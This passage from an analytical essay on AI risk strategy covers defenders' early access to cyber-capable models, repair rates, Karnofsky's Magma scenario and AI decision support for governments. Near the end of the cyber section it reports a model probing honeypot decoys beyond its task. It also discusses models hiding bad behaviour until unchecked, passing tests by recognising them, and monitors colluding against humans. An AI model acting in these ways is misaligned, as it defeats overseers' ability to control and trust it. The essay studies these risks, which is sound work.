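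In this theory of change, the developer gives the people who maintain important software early access to its model. They use it to find and repair flaws, and their users install the repairs. If repair is fast compared with the lead time, most of the flaws that a comparable model could exploit are gone by the time attackers have one. This raises *s*, the share of dangerous systems that defences stop, but only for attacks that depend on software flaws.

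### Who got Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code, and to test their defences. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to groups that support open-source security.

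Anthropic gave defenders access first because it expected similar capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. It hoped to eventually sell models of this class widely, but first had to build safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provides outside evidence of Mythos Preview's abilities. Its *cyber ranges* are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack without help. Anthropic reported in May, in its first update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both ranges. AISI acknowledged in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that the ranges have no defenders who respond and no penalty for setting off alarms. The result therefore applies to weakly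 protected networks and may not hold for well-guarded ones.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including providers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company chose partners whose code could lead to a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

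By late November Anthropic had turned this emergency measure into a standard way of selling its best models. The public version, Claude Fable, has safeguards that block or limit risky work, and Anthropic sells the same underlying model to vetted organisations under the name Claude Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices starting at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's prices. Since 6 October security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

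### GPT-6 Astra and Daybreak

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for defensive security work, while Daybreak Red gives partners models trained for vulnerability research. In August OpenAI added GPT-5.6-Cyber to the Red level. OpenAI designed the model to refuse less often when a risky request could also have a legitimate use, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

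On 1 September OpenAI announced that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI uses this label for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws on their own. OpenAI planned to release Astra to the public without its advanced cyber capabilities. According to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*, a small group of testers would get those capabilities first, followed by more defenders through Daybreak Blue.

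The public version depends on refusals. In tests designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried eight times would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI can close an account after the first few, but a safeguard of this quality is still more likely to delay a determined attacker than to stop one.

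A few days later, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and partnerships. The company described a "defender's window", a narrowing opportunity to close security gaps before attackers use them. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted defenders to use the support within six months and gave priority to those short of resources.

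### How long the lead lasts

The lead time that matters here is the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting a comparable one. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers measure how far the best open-weight models, which attackers can use unsupervised, trail the best closed ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, made such an estimate in May 2026 with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Epoch resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted the closed model as clearly better unless the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag was four months, or six when Epoch instead required the open model's actual score to be higher than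 the closed model's.

The true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. The index also excludes models that closed developers have not released.

In July AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cybersecurity alone. It gave them 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically trained novice to expert, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as one released five months before it. AISI also ran both models on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI summarised this as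 a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025, but DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on the simulated attack. It did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and wasn't the best of its time.

Other estimates are somewhat longer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the US frontier in overall capability, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index and found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, lagged by six to seven months.

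Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump, so these figures don't show how soon an open model will match it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out a little over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest closed models. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The later steps are harder, so Kimi K3 was further behind the American models than the step counts alone would indicate.

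But defenders may have less time than the lag in open models suggests. OpenAI started selling GPT-5.5 through its API on 23 April, sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI counts both among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. An attacker who can get around a closed model's safeguards doesn't have to wait for an open one. A hostile state might also steal a model or build one without announcing it. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards.

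### What a few months are worth

Suppose the share of flaws still open after *t* months is e^(−t/3), which means defenders close about 28% of the remaining flaws each month. The figures are illustrative, and the last column assumes that flaws are repaired independently of one another.

| Lead time | Share of flaws still open | Chance that a system with 20 flaws has none left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 26% | 0.2% |
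| 6 months | 14% | 5% |
| 7 months | 10% | 13% |
| 12 months | 2% | 69% |

Extending the lead from four months to seven removes more than half of the flaws that would otherwise remain. Even so, a system that started with 20 flaws will probably still have at least one. The repairs are useful anyway, because many attacks need several flaws in a row and other defences may catch the attacker. But even if only a small share of flaws across the economy remains open, almost every large system could have a way in.

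The 3 in the formula is the repair time in months. The result depends only on the ratio of lead time to repair time, so halving the repair time has the same effect as doubling the lead. Defenders have some control over how quickly they repair their own software, but little over how quickly Chinese laboratories release models.

The formula also covers only the flaws that the defenders' model can find. A more capable model will find others, so defenders need a new head start with each generation. The developer has to stay ahead of its rivals to provide one, which gives a careful company a defensible reason to keep racing.

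### Flaws found and flaws repaired

In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, finding flaws stopped being the hard part. Anthropic reported in May that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that several partners were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Businesses using Claude Security, a tool based on one of Anthropic's public models, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

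These organisations were repairing their own code. Open-source software usually depends on volunteers, and progress there has been much slower. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source projects. The counts for 2 November cover Mythos Preview and all other Claude models:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
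| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |
| Repair installed by users | no count |

The reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without an outside review, so some may be false alarms. Maintainers had repaired about 12% of all the reported flaws. Anthropic warns that many users may not have installed even those repairs, and its dashboard doesn't track installation. The theory of change therefore has the least evidence for its last step, protecting users.

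The dashboard also allows a rough estimate of the repair time. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 flaws reported and 97 repaired as of 22 May. Between then and November, an average of about 3,000 reported flaws were open, and maintainers repaired about 100 a month, or roughly 3% of them. At that pace, the repair time is about 30 months instead of 3. After a four-month lead, 88% of the flaws would still be open, and after seven months, 79%.

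The true pace may be faster than this. Maintainers sometimes release a repair without announcing it, and the totals include minor flaws that nobody is in a hurry to fix. Anthropic also removed duplicates before the November update, which lowered the number of reported flaws (*About this dashboard*, 2026). These corrections don't look large enough to close a tenfold gap. Anthropic also reported in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw. But by then they had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, so that average presumably leaves out the slow cases.

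Outsiders found it hard to check the early figures. In June VulnCheck, a security company, found only 27 repaired flaws listed on the dashboard, although Anthropic had counted 88 public advisories. The one flaw that VulnCheck could identify from Anthropic's original announcement was missing, though it had appeared by November. Such gaps exist partly because Anthropic withholds details until users have had time to update, since a published description would also help attackers.

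Repairs are slow mainly because people have to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. Some maintainers, already flooded with worthless AI-written reports, asked Anthropic to slow down. Patches also create work for users. Palo Alto Networks, a security company and Glasswing partner, put over five times as many patches as usual into one release. A hospital that tests every update before installing it would then have much more to test. CyberScoop reported that the Cloud Security Alliance and two other security bodies thought organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

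Anthropic accepts that there are new risks while flaws are found quickly but fixed slowly, so it is shifting its support from finding flaws to fixing them. Many Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview to write fixes and to check new code before release. In August Anthropic also offered open-source developers $35 million in credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The credits pay for more use of the model, which helps if it can take over checking fixes as well as writing them. If a volunteer still has to approve every change, the credits may only increase the number of changes waiting for approval.

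### Who chooses the defenders

Early access is valuable, and for months two companies decided who got it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic had no timetable for a formal application process. The companies also have commercial interests in the choice. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners, and participants could buy the model through their cloud services. So much of the world runs on these three companies' software that they were sensible choices anyway, but an outsider can't easily tell whether that or the commercial interest counted for more.

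Anthropic replied to part of this by suggesting that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over such projects. The application process it opened in October is a more practical improvement, although Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

After Anthropic released Mythos 5, the US government used export controls to make the company suspend all access to that model and to Fable 5. When the government allowed Mythos 5 to return, Anthropic restored it first for a set of American organisations. Defenders in other countries therefore depend on the US government as well as the developer, and can lose access in the middle of their work.

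Many defenders are left out for simpler reasons. A small hospital or a town's water company may have no security team, and Anthropic's verification programme requires a paid plan. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the best cyber tools, while Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion. The argument for starting with so few is that repairs to widely used code protect everyone who installs them, even those without access to the model. OpenAI tries to reach the others with subsidies and through security companies that already serve them, an arrangement it has widened.

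Each new organisation given access adds employees who could misuse the model and logins that an intruder could steal. Anthropic requires Glasswing partners to meet security standards and by default keeps records of Mythos use for 30 days to look for misuse, which is much easier with 200 customers than with 200,000.

### Biology and misaligned AGI

This strategy suits software unusually well because a repair, once written, can be copied for almost nothing and works on every machine that runs the program. Vaccines have to be tested and manufactured, and people have to agree to take them. If the repair time in the formula were 36 months for a new biological threat, a seven-month lead would leave 82% of the exposure in place. In the earlier example with four kinds of attack, cheaper software defence doesn't change the outcome as long as defending against pathogens remains too expensive.

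Anthropic thinks the approach has wider uses. It expects AI to strengthen attackers and defenders in other fields too, and says Glasswing taught it a lot about what to do when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. It has since opened a programme that gives vetted life scientists access to advanced biology capabilities, so customer vetting can be used in more than one field. Early access might help researchers design a treatment sooner, but it wouldn't shorten a clinical trial by as much.

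Repaired software would give a misaligned AGI fewer ways to break into other computers. It would also make a developer's model weights harder to steal, which could keep *n* down. But a misaligned AGI could act before release from inside its developer's network, using access the developer gave it, and the lag between closed and open models doesn't predict when that might happen. The strategy also doesn't reduce *q*, the chance that another project builds a misaligned AGI.

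Defenders also take a risk if their own model is misaligned, because they give it access to the code and networks that most need protection. OpenAI tested its models on difficult tasks with *honeypots*, decoy systems that the model was not supposed to touch. According to The National CIO Review, when GPT-5.6 Sol ran without its production safeguards, it tried to get into the decoys in 56% of runs. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model it gave Daybreak partners in August, on GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra stayed within its assigned task in comparable tests, which OpenAI ran after pausing some training to strengthen its controls. That is encouraging, but a misaligned model that recognised the decoys would also have passed.

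## Helping governments decide and monitor: Karnofsky's scenario and AI decision support

A government can inspect a project that may be building a misaligned AGI, cut off its supply of chips or shut it down. The owner of the first aligned AGI might therefore do more good by helping officials notice and respond to dangerous projects in time than by helping defenders repair software. In such *decision support*, AI supplies analysis, forecasts, monitoring and options, while people make the decisions.

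### The deployment problem

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described the problem behind this strategy in a blog post, *Racing through a minefield* (2022). He distinguished the technical problem of making a powerful AI behave as intended from the *deployment problem*, which is what someone about to build such a system should do. A developer that moves too fast may cause a catastrophe, but if it moves too slowly, someone less careful may cause one first. The title compares AI developers to racers in a minefield, who each want to be ahead even though a single mine could endanger them all.

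Karnofsky assumed that developers could build *transformative AI* this century, meaning AI that could automate everything humans do to advance science and technology. He also assumed a significant risk that such systems would have dangerous aims, and that people would find this hard to detect. Training that penalises bad behaviour might only teach a system to hide it until nobody can stop the system. Honest developers could therefore disagree about whether a given system is safe, and Karnofsky warned that each would be biased towards trusting its own.

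Karnofsky called developers and governments *cautious* if they take misalignment very seriously and *incautious* if they don't. His basic hope was that at any given time, cautious actors would together have enough power to *contain* the incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or by stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe. In the model of *n*, *q* and *s*, successful containment corresponds to a high *s*.

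Karnofsky thought the situation would be nerve-wracking even if alignment turned out to be fairly easy. Even if making a system safe took only about 10% more effort than building a dangerous one, many projects would have to make that effort. If, for illustration, there were 20 projects and each had a 95% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them would is only 36%. Customers may not demand the extra work, because a system can be safe enough to sell long before it is safe enough to rule out a catastrophe.

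### Magma and IAIA

Karnofsky imagined a company called Magma in a world otherwise much like today's. Magma has good reason to think it can develop transformative AI within a year. It then has between six months and two years to take special precautions before anyone else is likely to deploy a comparable system. It faces *action risk*, the danger that its own system turns out to be misaligned, and *inaction risk*, the danger that it holds back and somebody else deploys a worse one.

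The other main organization in the scenario is IAIA, a hypothetical international AI agency that tracks advanced projects and acts against dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to a body set up by treaty. Karnofsky expected its influence to come mainly from informal legitimacy. It would employ the best experts and make well-argued recommendations that governments would follow by default.

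At first, Magma's systems aren't safe enough to help. Magma works on alignment and security and tries to make deals with competitors, while IAIA monitors projects and encourages good practice. Once Magma is confident that some of its systems are both very powerful and unlikely to cause a catastrophe, it can deploy them against inaction risk. Karnofsky hoped that safe systems would spread before dangerous ones were ready and attract more resources because people trusted them. Cautious developers could also use the safe systems to build the next generation and stay ahead. This is one way aligned systems could become the majority, a condition Christiano assumes in his argument.

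If trust were not enough to secure that lead and dangerous projects caught up, IAIA could recommend that governments suppress dangerous AI development worldwide by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and credible threats of military force. This would have the same aim as a pivotal act, but governments would do the coercing, with an international agency advising them. Karnofsky could even imagine Magma and IAIA supporting the deployment of a system with a real risk of catastrophic misalignment if others were about to deploy something worse, though he thought this should be a last resort.

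Karnofsky also described a later period when misalignment is no longer a serious worry but people and governments might use advanced technology to seize power.

The scenario assumes that Magma and IAIA both do what is good for humanity and trust each other. Karnofsky chose this rosy assumption to show what might be possible, but success is far from certain even then. *Discussing how to align Transformative AI if it's developed* extends the scenario, and its two contributors put the chance that Magma avoids an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 25% and 56%. They thought that doubling or halving the total effort spent on reducing AI risk would shift the relative risk by only about 3% and 0.4% respectively. These are personal judgements with wide ranges, and the two estimates of Magma's chances differ by about a factor of two even though the contributors worked through the scenario together.

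### Six kinds of action

Karnofsky grouped what cautious actors could do into six kinds of action. An aligned AGI could contribute to each.

| Kind of action | What people would do | What aligned AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Make their own systems less likely to be misaligned | Safety research |
| Threat assessment | Measure and demonstrate how dangerous AI systems are | Detailed demonstrations of how harm could happen |
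| Avoiding races | Make deals with competitors, or merge with them | Monitoring of each party that reveals only signs of risk |
| Selective information sharing | Spread safety methods and protect model weights | Stronger security and clearer communication about risk |
| Global monitoring | Find dangerous projects and stop them | Detection of such projects, and help in interfering with them |
| Defensive deployment | Put safe systems to use quickly | Repair of security flaws, and competition with misaligned systems for money and allies |

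Threat assessment can be useful whatever it finds. Evidence of great danger could persuade many developers to slow down, while evidence that the danger is small would let cautious developers move faster. Karnofsky thought this faster progress could be good because the cautious developers would then be in the lead. Watching a system's ordinary behaviour may not reveal how dangerous it is, so researchers might have to examine its internal workings or deliberately train a weaker system to show a dangerous pattern.

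Two companies may both prefer to go slowly but speed up because each expects the other to. They could share safety information or even merge, within the limits of competition law. One reader doubted that the pressure to race was that strong. The companies probably don't know what they would do with great power, and thinking about it might show them that their plans are similar. That could help with companies that care about safety, but companies that don't see safety as a problem have no reason to slow down.

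Selective sharing is difficult because, for example, a demonstration of what a new model can do may warn a regulator but also show a rival that a similar model is within reach. Karnofsky therefore wanted developers to practise deciding case by case what to publish, what to share only with cautious developers and what to keep secret.

Karnofsky expected global monitoring to grow out of voluntary standards. Experts would agree on tests for dangerous systems, and the leading companies would commit not to build or deploy any system that failed. New companies would feel pressure from employees and investors to do the same. Governments would later turn these standards into regulations and treaties, and would look for projects that used huge amounts of computing power without explaining their safety practices. The United States already monitors other countries for signs of nuclear weapons development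 without their permission.

### What the tools would do

Karnofsky wrote mostly about what actors should do and less about the software they would use. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, fills much of that gap. It argues that people should deliberately speed up the development of AI applications that help humanity handle catastrophic risks.

Forecasting tools could warn officials about new technologies and their strategic effects. If rival governments trusted the same forecasting system because of its track record, they might also come to expect the same things. Negotiation tools could search many possible agreements, even with many parties and little time, and could use each party's secrets without revealing them to the others.

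Verification tools could help when every government would accept an agreement if it trusted the others to keep it. An AI could inspect a data centre and report only whether its owner has broken the rules. Karnofsky suggested giving AI chips features that let other parties monitor the chips' use or even shut them down. States could exchange access to these features, much as the Treaty on Open Skies let its members fly over one another's territory to observe military activity.

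Large training runs should be harder to hide than a secret kept by a few people, because they need a lot of hardware. In a discussion of Karnofsky's later work, one participant argued that even an escaped superhuman AI would need so much computing infrastructure that it might be easier to find than an escaped prisoner. Another agreed that this could put people in a strong position, but saw no sign of the large tracking effort this would require.

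False alarms could also cause trouble. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of a year's 1,000 large training runs are dangerous. A monitor that catches 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 5% of the others raises nine correct alarms and about 50 false ones. Officials who investigate every alarm would find about 85% of them mistaken, and may stop paying attention. A monitor looking for something rare has to be very accurate before its warnings justify drastic action.

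Forethought expects markets to develop many useful tools eventually, but perhaps months or years later than possible. When AI is improving quickly, a delay of a few months might mean that people can't verify an agreement when they need to. Without needing a rival's consent, supporters can collect training data, build tests for negotiation tools or persuade developers to set aside computing power for these tools. Forethought guesses that about 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on this area.

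The order matters because an aligned AI may be better at some things than others. A reader of Karnofsky's later work worried that a system might speed up capabilities research much more than it speeds up alignment or coordination. Its operators could then create new dangers faster than the system helped them respond.

Forethought also warns that coordination tools could help a small group take power and keep it. Tools for making binding commitments could start a race to make credible threats, or lock humanity into decisions it is not yet wise enough to make well.

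### From good advice to a project abroad

For decision support to stop a dangerous project, several things have to go right:

1. The AI's advice is correct.
2. The responsible officials see it in time.
3. They believe it.
4. They have the authority to act on it.
5. Their action reaches projects in other countries.

For illustration, if each of the five links has a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the whole chain has a 17% chance of holding. At 90% each, the chance rises to 59%. But if four links are at 90% and the other is at 20%, it is only 13%, so a better model can't make up for a government that has no power to act.

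Even a 17% chance of success would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 35% to about 46% in the earlier example with ten other projects, assuming a working chain would let governments stop every dangerous project. Governments may also be able to try more than once. Three attempts would give a 42% chance of at least one success if they were independent, but the same weakness could cause all three to fail.

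### Is the advice right?

AI forecasting has improved quickly. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), Schoenegger and Park found in 2023 that GPT-4 did not significantly beat answering 50% to every yes-or-no question in a live tournament. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that by October 2025, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.081.

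The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems, including entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, have probably since caught up with superforecasters on this benchmark. In May 2026, AI matched superforecasters on questions that the benchmark generates automatically from real-world data, such as economic and conflict statistics. A system from Cassi then became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms.

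Results in open competition are less one-sided. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a bot using Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd out of 1,130 human entrants. But it also ranked 33rd among the 54 who forecast on most of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group. The bot didn't use the best model available, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* found that a few top human forecasters were no longer confident they could beat the bots.

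These results mostly concern questions that are settled soon. In the spring 2026 bot tournament run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, all 297 scored questions were due to be settled between January and May. An official deciding whether to halt an AGI project would be asking about something that has never happened. Nobody can check a forecaster's record on that kind of question, and a good record on elections or share prices may not carry over.

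Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found a more specific weakness. They asked up to 30 language models to forecast quantities whose growth was accelerating but might suddenly stop, giving a range of possible values instead of a single probability. The more capable models tended to do worse.

In one experiment, the models saw the first 60 steps of 50 simulated epidemics as unlabelled numbers and had to forecast up to 210 steps ahead. In every case, a public health measure later reversed the growth. Models with higher general capability tended to be less accurate (rank correlation −0.62), but they tended to be more accurate when the numbers grew in a straight line before a similar drop (+0.61). The more capable models were better at recognising exponential growth, so the upper end of their forecast range was far too high when the growth stopped.

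The same thing happened with real data. For American measles outbreaks between 1928 and 1962, more capable models gave better forecasts two weeks ahead but worse ones from about three months ahead onward. Claude Opus 4.6's output included the possibility that a currency reform would end Brazil's hyperinflation, but its forecasts still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were roughly seven million times too high. Telling models what the data represented reversed the problem for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation.

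A yes-or-no benchmark can hide the fact that more capable models made worse forecasts on these tasks. When Merrill and colleagues converted the same forecasts into answers about whether a value would pass a threshold, the more capable models no longer looked worse. High scores on ForecastBench are therefore weak evidence about an AI's ability to forecast the speed of AI progress, which may also accelerate for years and then slow down. An AI that expects the trend to continue could tell a government that a rival's AGI is much closer than it is. The experiments didn't include an AGI, which might know when to expect a trend to break, but on these tasks general improvement alone made the forecasts worse.

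### Do officials use it?

Even an excellent forecast can't help officials who don't have the system. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) argued that the US government was falling behind private companies and that the gap would probably widen. Agencies have too few technical staff, old computer systems, scattered data and complicated purchasing rules. Their staff also have little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose if it fails. The Department of Defense held 70–90% of federal AI contracts, depending on whether they were measured by value or number, while the civilian agencies most relevant to AI governance moved more slowly.

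The number of AI uses that civilian agencies disclosed more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* reports that three administrations in a row have made adoption a priority. Gallup reports that fewer than 0.3% of public-sector job advertisements relate to AI, but that public employees' use of AI has stayed much closer to private-sector levels than this shortage of specialists would suggest, especially in 2025.

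This evidence, drawn from surveys, contracts and lists of uses, shows that officials have access to AI, but not that they make better decisions with it. Testing whether they do would require controlled trials in which some officials used AI and others worked without it. Drafting a letter with a chatbot is also very different from relying on one during a crisis.

Political messages also affect adoption, because employees who expect a tool to replace them have little reason to help make it work. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led, presented AI as a way to reduce the workforce. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* argues that this made a difficult environment worse, and recommends presenting AI as a way to improve services instead.

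Forethought suggests several ways to speed up procurement. An agency could accept a security approval that another agency has already given. Standard contracts, higher pay for technical staff, and clear rules that separate low-risk uses from dangerous ones would also help. Forethought would give priority to agencies whose work bears directly on AI risk. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security could use AI to monitor compliance with export controls, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology could use it to test new systems quickly.

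Forethought argues for starting early partly because an agency that waits may have to adopt AI during a crisis, when it has no time for testing and depends heavily on a few suppliers. Experts outside government could prepare by forming emergency teams that agencies could borrow at short notice. If the federal government remains ineffective anyway, Forethought suggests building alternatives such as independent auditors, state-level governance and institutions in other countries. These could provide good advice, but they usually can't order a company to stop.

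### Would belief track the truth?

Officials who receive AI advice still have to decide whether to trust it, and a persuasive AI could sway that decision. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to worry about this. The study, by the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and others, first appeared in June and covers almost 19,000 text conversations with about 6,900 people.

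In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours on paid research. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

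The debaters then practised against the AI in two four-hour sessions, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive the conversations were.

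Accuracy mattered much less. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to feel their partner had lied (correlation 0.05). Inaccurate claims also left people feeling they had learned a lot. A long, detailed briefing could therefore make an official more confident even if the AI was wrong.

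There are reasons to expect officials to do better. The participants were online volunteers talking to a stranger for about 14 minutes, whereas a minister can ask advisers for a second opinion. The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade, which a decision-support system shouldn't do. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up five to ten months later. But an official may use the same system every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues think the real-world effects may depend on how often people talk to AI. A decision to shut down a company or threaten another country can also do lasting damage before the effect fades.

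The chance that officials believe the advice is therefore a misleading measure of success. Suppose, for illustration, that the advice is right 70% of the time. If officials believe 90% of it, whether or not it is right, they follow correct advice in 63% of cases and wrong advice in 27%. If they check it, and believe 80% of correct advice but only 20% of wrong advice, the figures are 56% and 6%. Checking makes them miss some good decisions but prevents most of the bad ones.

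Governments can also come to rely too heavily on AI gradually, without any single piece of bad advice. A reader of *The AI Adoption Gap* thought it should discuss its proposals' downsides more thoroughly, beginning with government dependence on AI. Forethought warns that people who control a government's AI systems could shape how those systems behave, and that officials may unknowingly rely on a system built to advance a particular agenda. It recommends testing systems in-house, separating the officials who buy AI from those who regulate AI companies, and keeping staff qualified to take over if an automated system fails.

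That last measure will be hard to keep up, because staff who rarely do a task without AI may lose the skill. A government could reduce this risk by having staff make their own forecasts before they see the AI's, then comparing both with what happened. It could also use a second system from another developer to look for errors. Karnofsky proposed using AI systems to check one another, but said developers would have to take special care to prevent them from cooperating against humans. Even without cooperating, two models trained on similar data may make the same mistake.

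### Authority and reach

A regulator may correctly conclude that a project is dangerous but have no legal power to intervene. Karnofsky suggested that a legislature could authorise the executive in advance to act quickly on recommendations from an agency like IAIA. Experts could also work out the details of possible laws before they are needed, since a government can adopt a policy more easily when people have already examined its benefits and drawbacks. AI could do much of that drafting, but legislators would still have to pass the laws.

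The final link, reaching projects in other countries, may be the weakest. A government can control companies on its own territory and sometimes foreign companies that need its chips or customers. Beyond that, it has to rely on agreements, sanctions or force. Verification tools could make an agreement easier to accept, including one between the United States and China, but they don't give either side a reason to want one.

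Negotiation tools have a similar limit. In the discussion of Karnofsky's later work, one participant argued that conflicts usually arise because people believe they are competing for a fixed amount of something, and that the remedy is to find deals that benefit both sides. Another pointed out that Europe had expanded trade with Russia partly for this reason, but this hadn't prevented the invasion of Ukraine. If leaders care more about national greatness than prosperity, no tool can find a bargain that satisfies everyone. AGI may be an easier case because a misaligned system would also threaten the country that built it, but only if each side believes this.

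### Advice that speeds up the race

A government that learns how powerful AGI will be may decide to build its own. Because of this danger, Karnofsky wanted anyone who asks governments to intervene to already have good relationships with them, so that officials don't simply conclude they must deploy the most advanced AI before their rivals do.

The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* shows how easily early warning can serve that purpose. It recommends *horizon-scanning*, or forecasting where AI is heading, as part of the federal government's role in "winning the AI race". The government would use the forecasts to prepare to facilitate AI's progress and to remove regulations in advance. An official worried about misalignment might ask for the same forecasts in order to slow a project down.

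Decision support could encourage a race even if its advice were balanced. Forethought warns that other countries may see American adoption of AI as a threat and automate more recklessly in response. Government demand would also increase investment in AI development, leaving society less time to prepare. To reduce these risks, Forethought recommends developing civilian uses that benefit several countries and not treating AI mainly as a military technology. But monitoring and intelligence analysis have obvious military uses, so reassurances alone would not be enough for a rival. One option is to give both sides the same verification system and let each inspect how it works.

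A defender of decision support could reply that governments will discover the strategic value of AGI anyway. If they are going to race by default, accurate advice about misalignment can only give them a reason to slow down. The effect of the advice depends largely on whether officials believe both that AGI is powerful and that it could be dangerous. A developer can show within minutes that its AI is powerful, for example by having it break into a test network. It is much harder to show that a system which behaves well today would turn against its operators later. Officials who accept the evidence of power but doubt the evidence of danger will want to build AGI first, which could increase both the number of projects and the risk each one takes.

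## Who controls a system in government hands: Anthropic and the US Department of Defense
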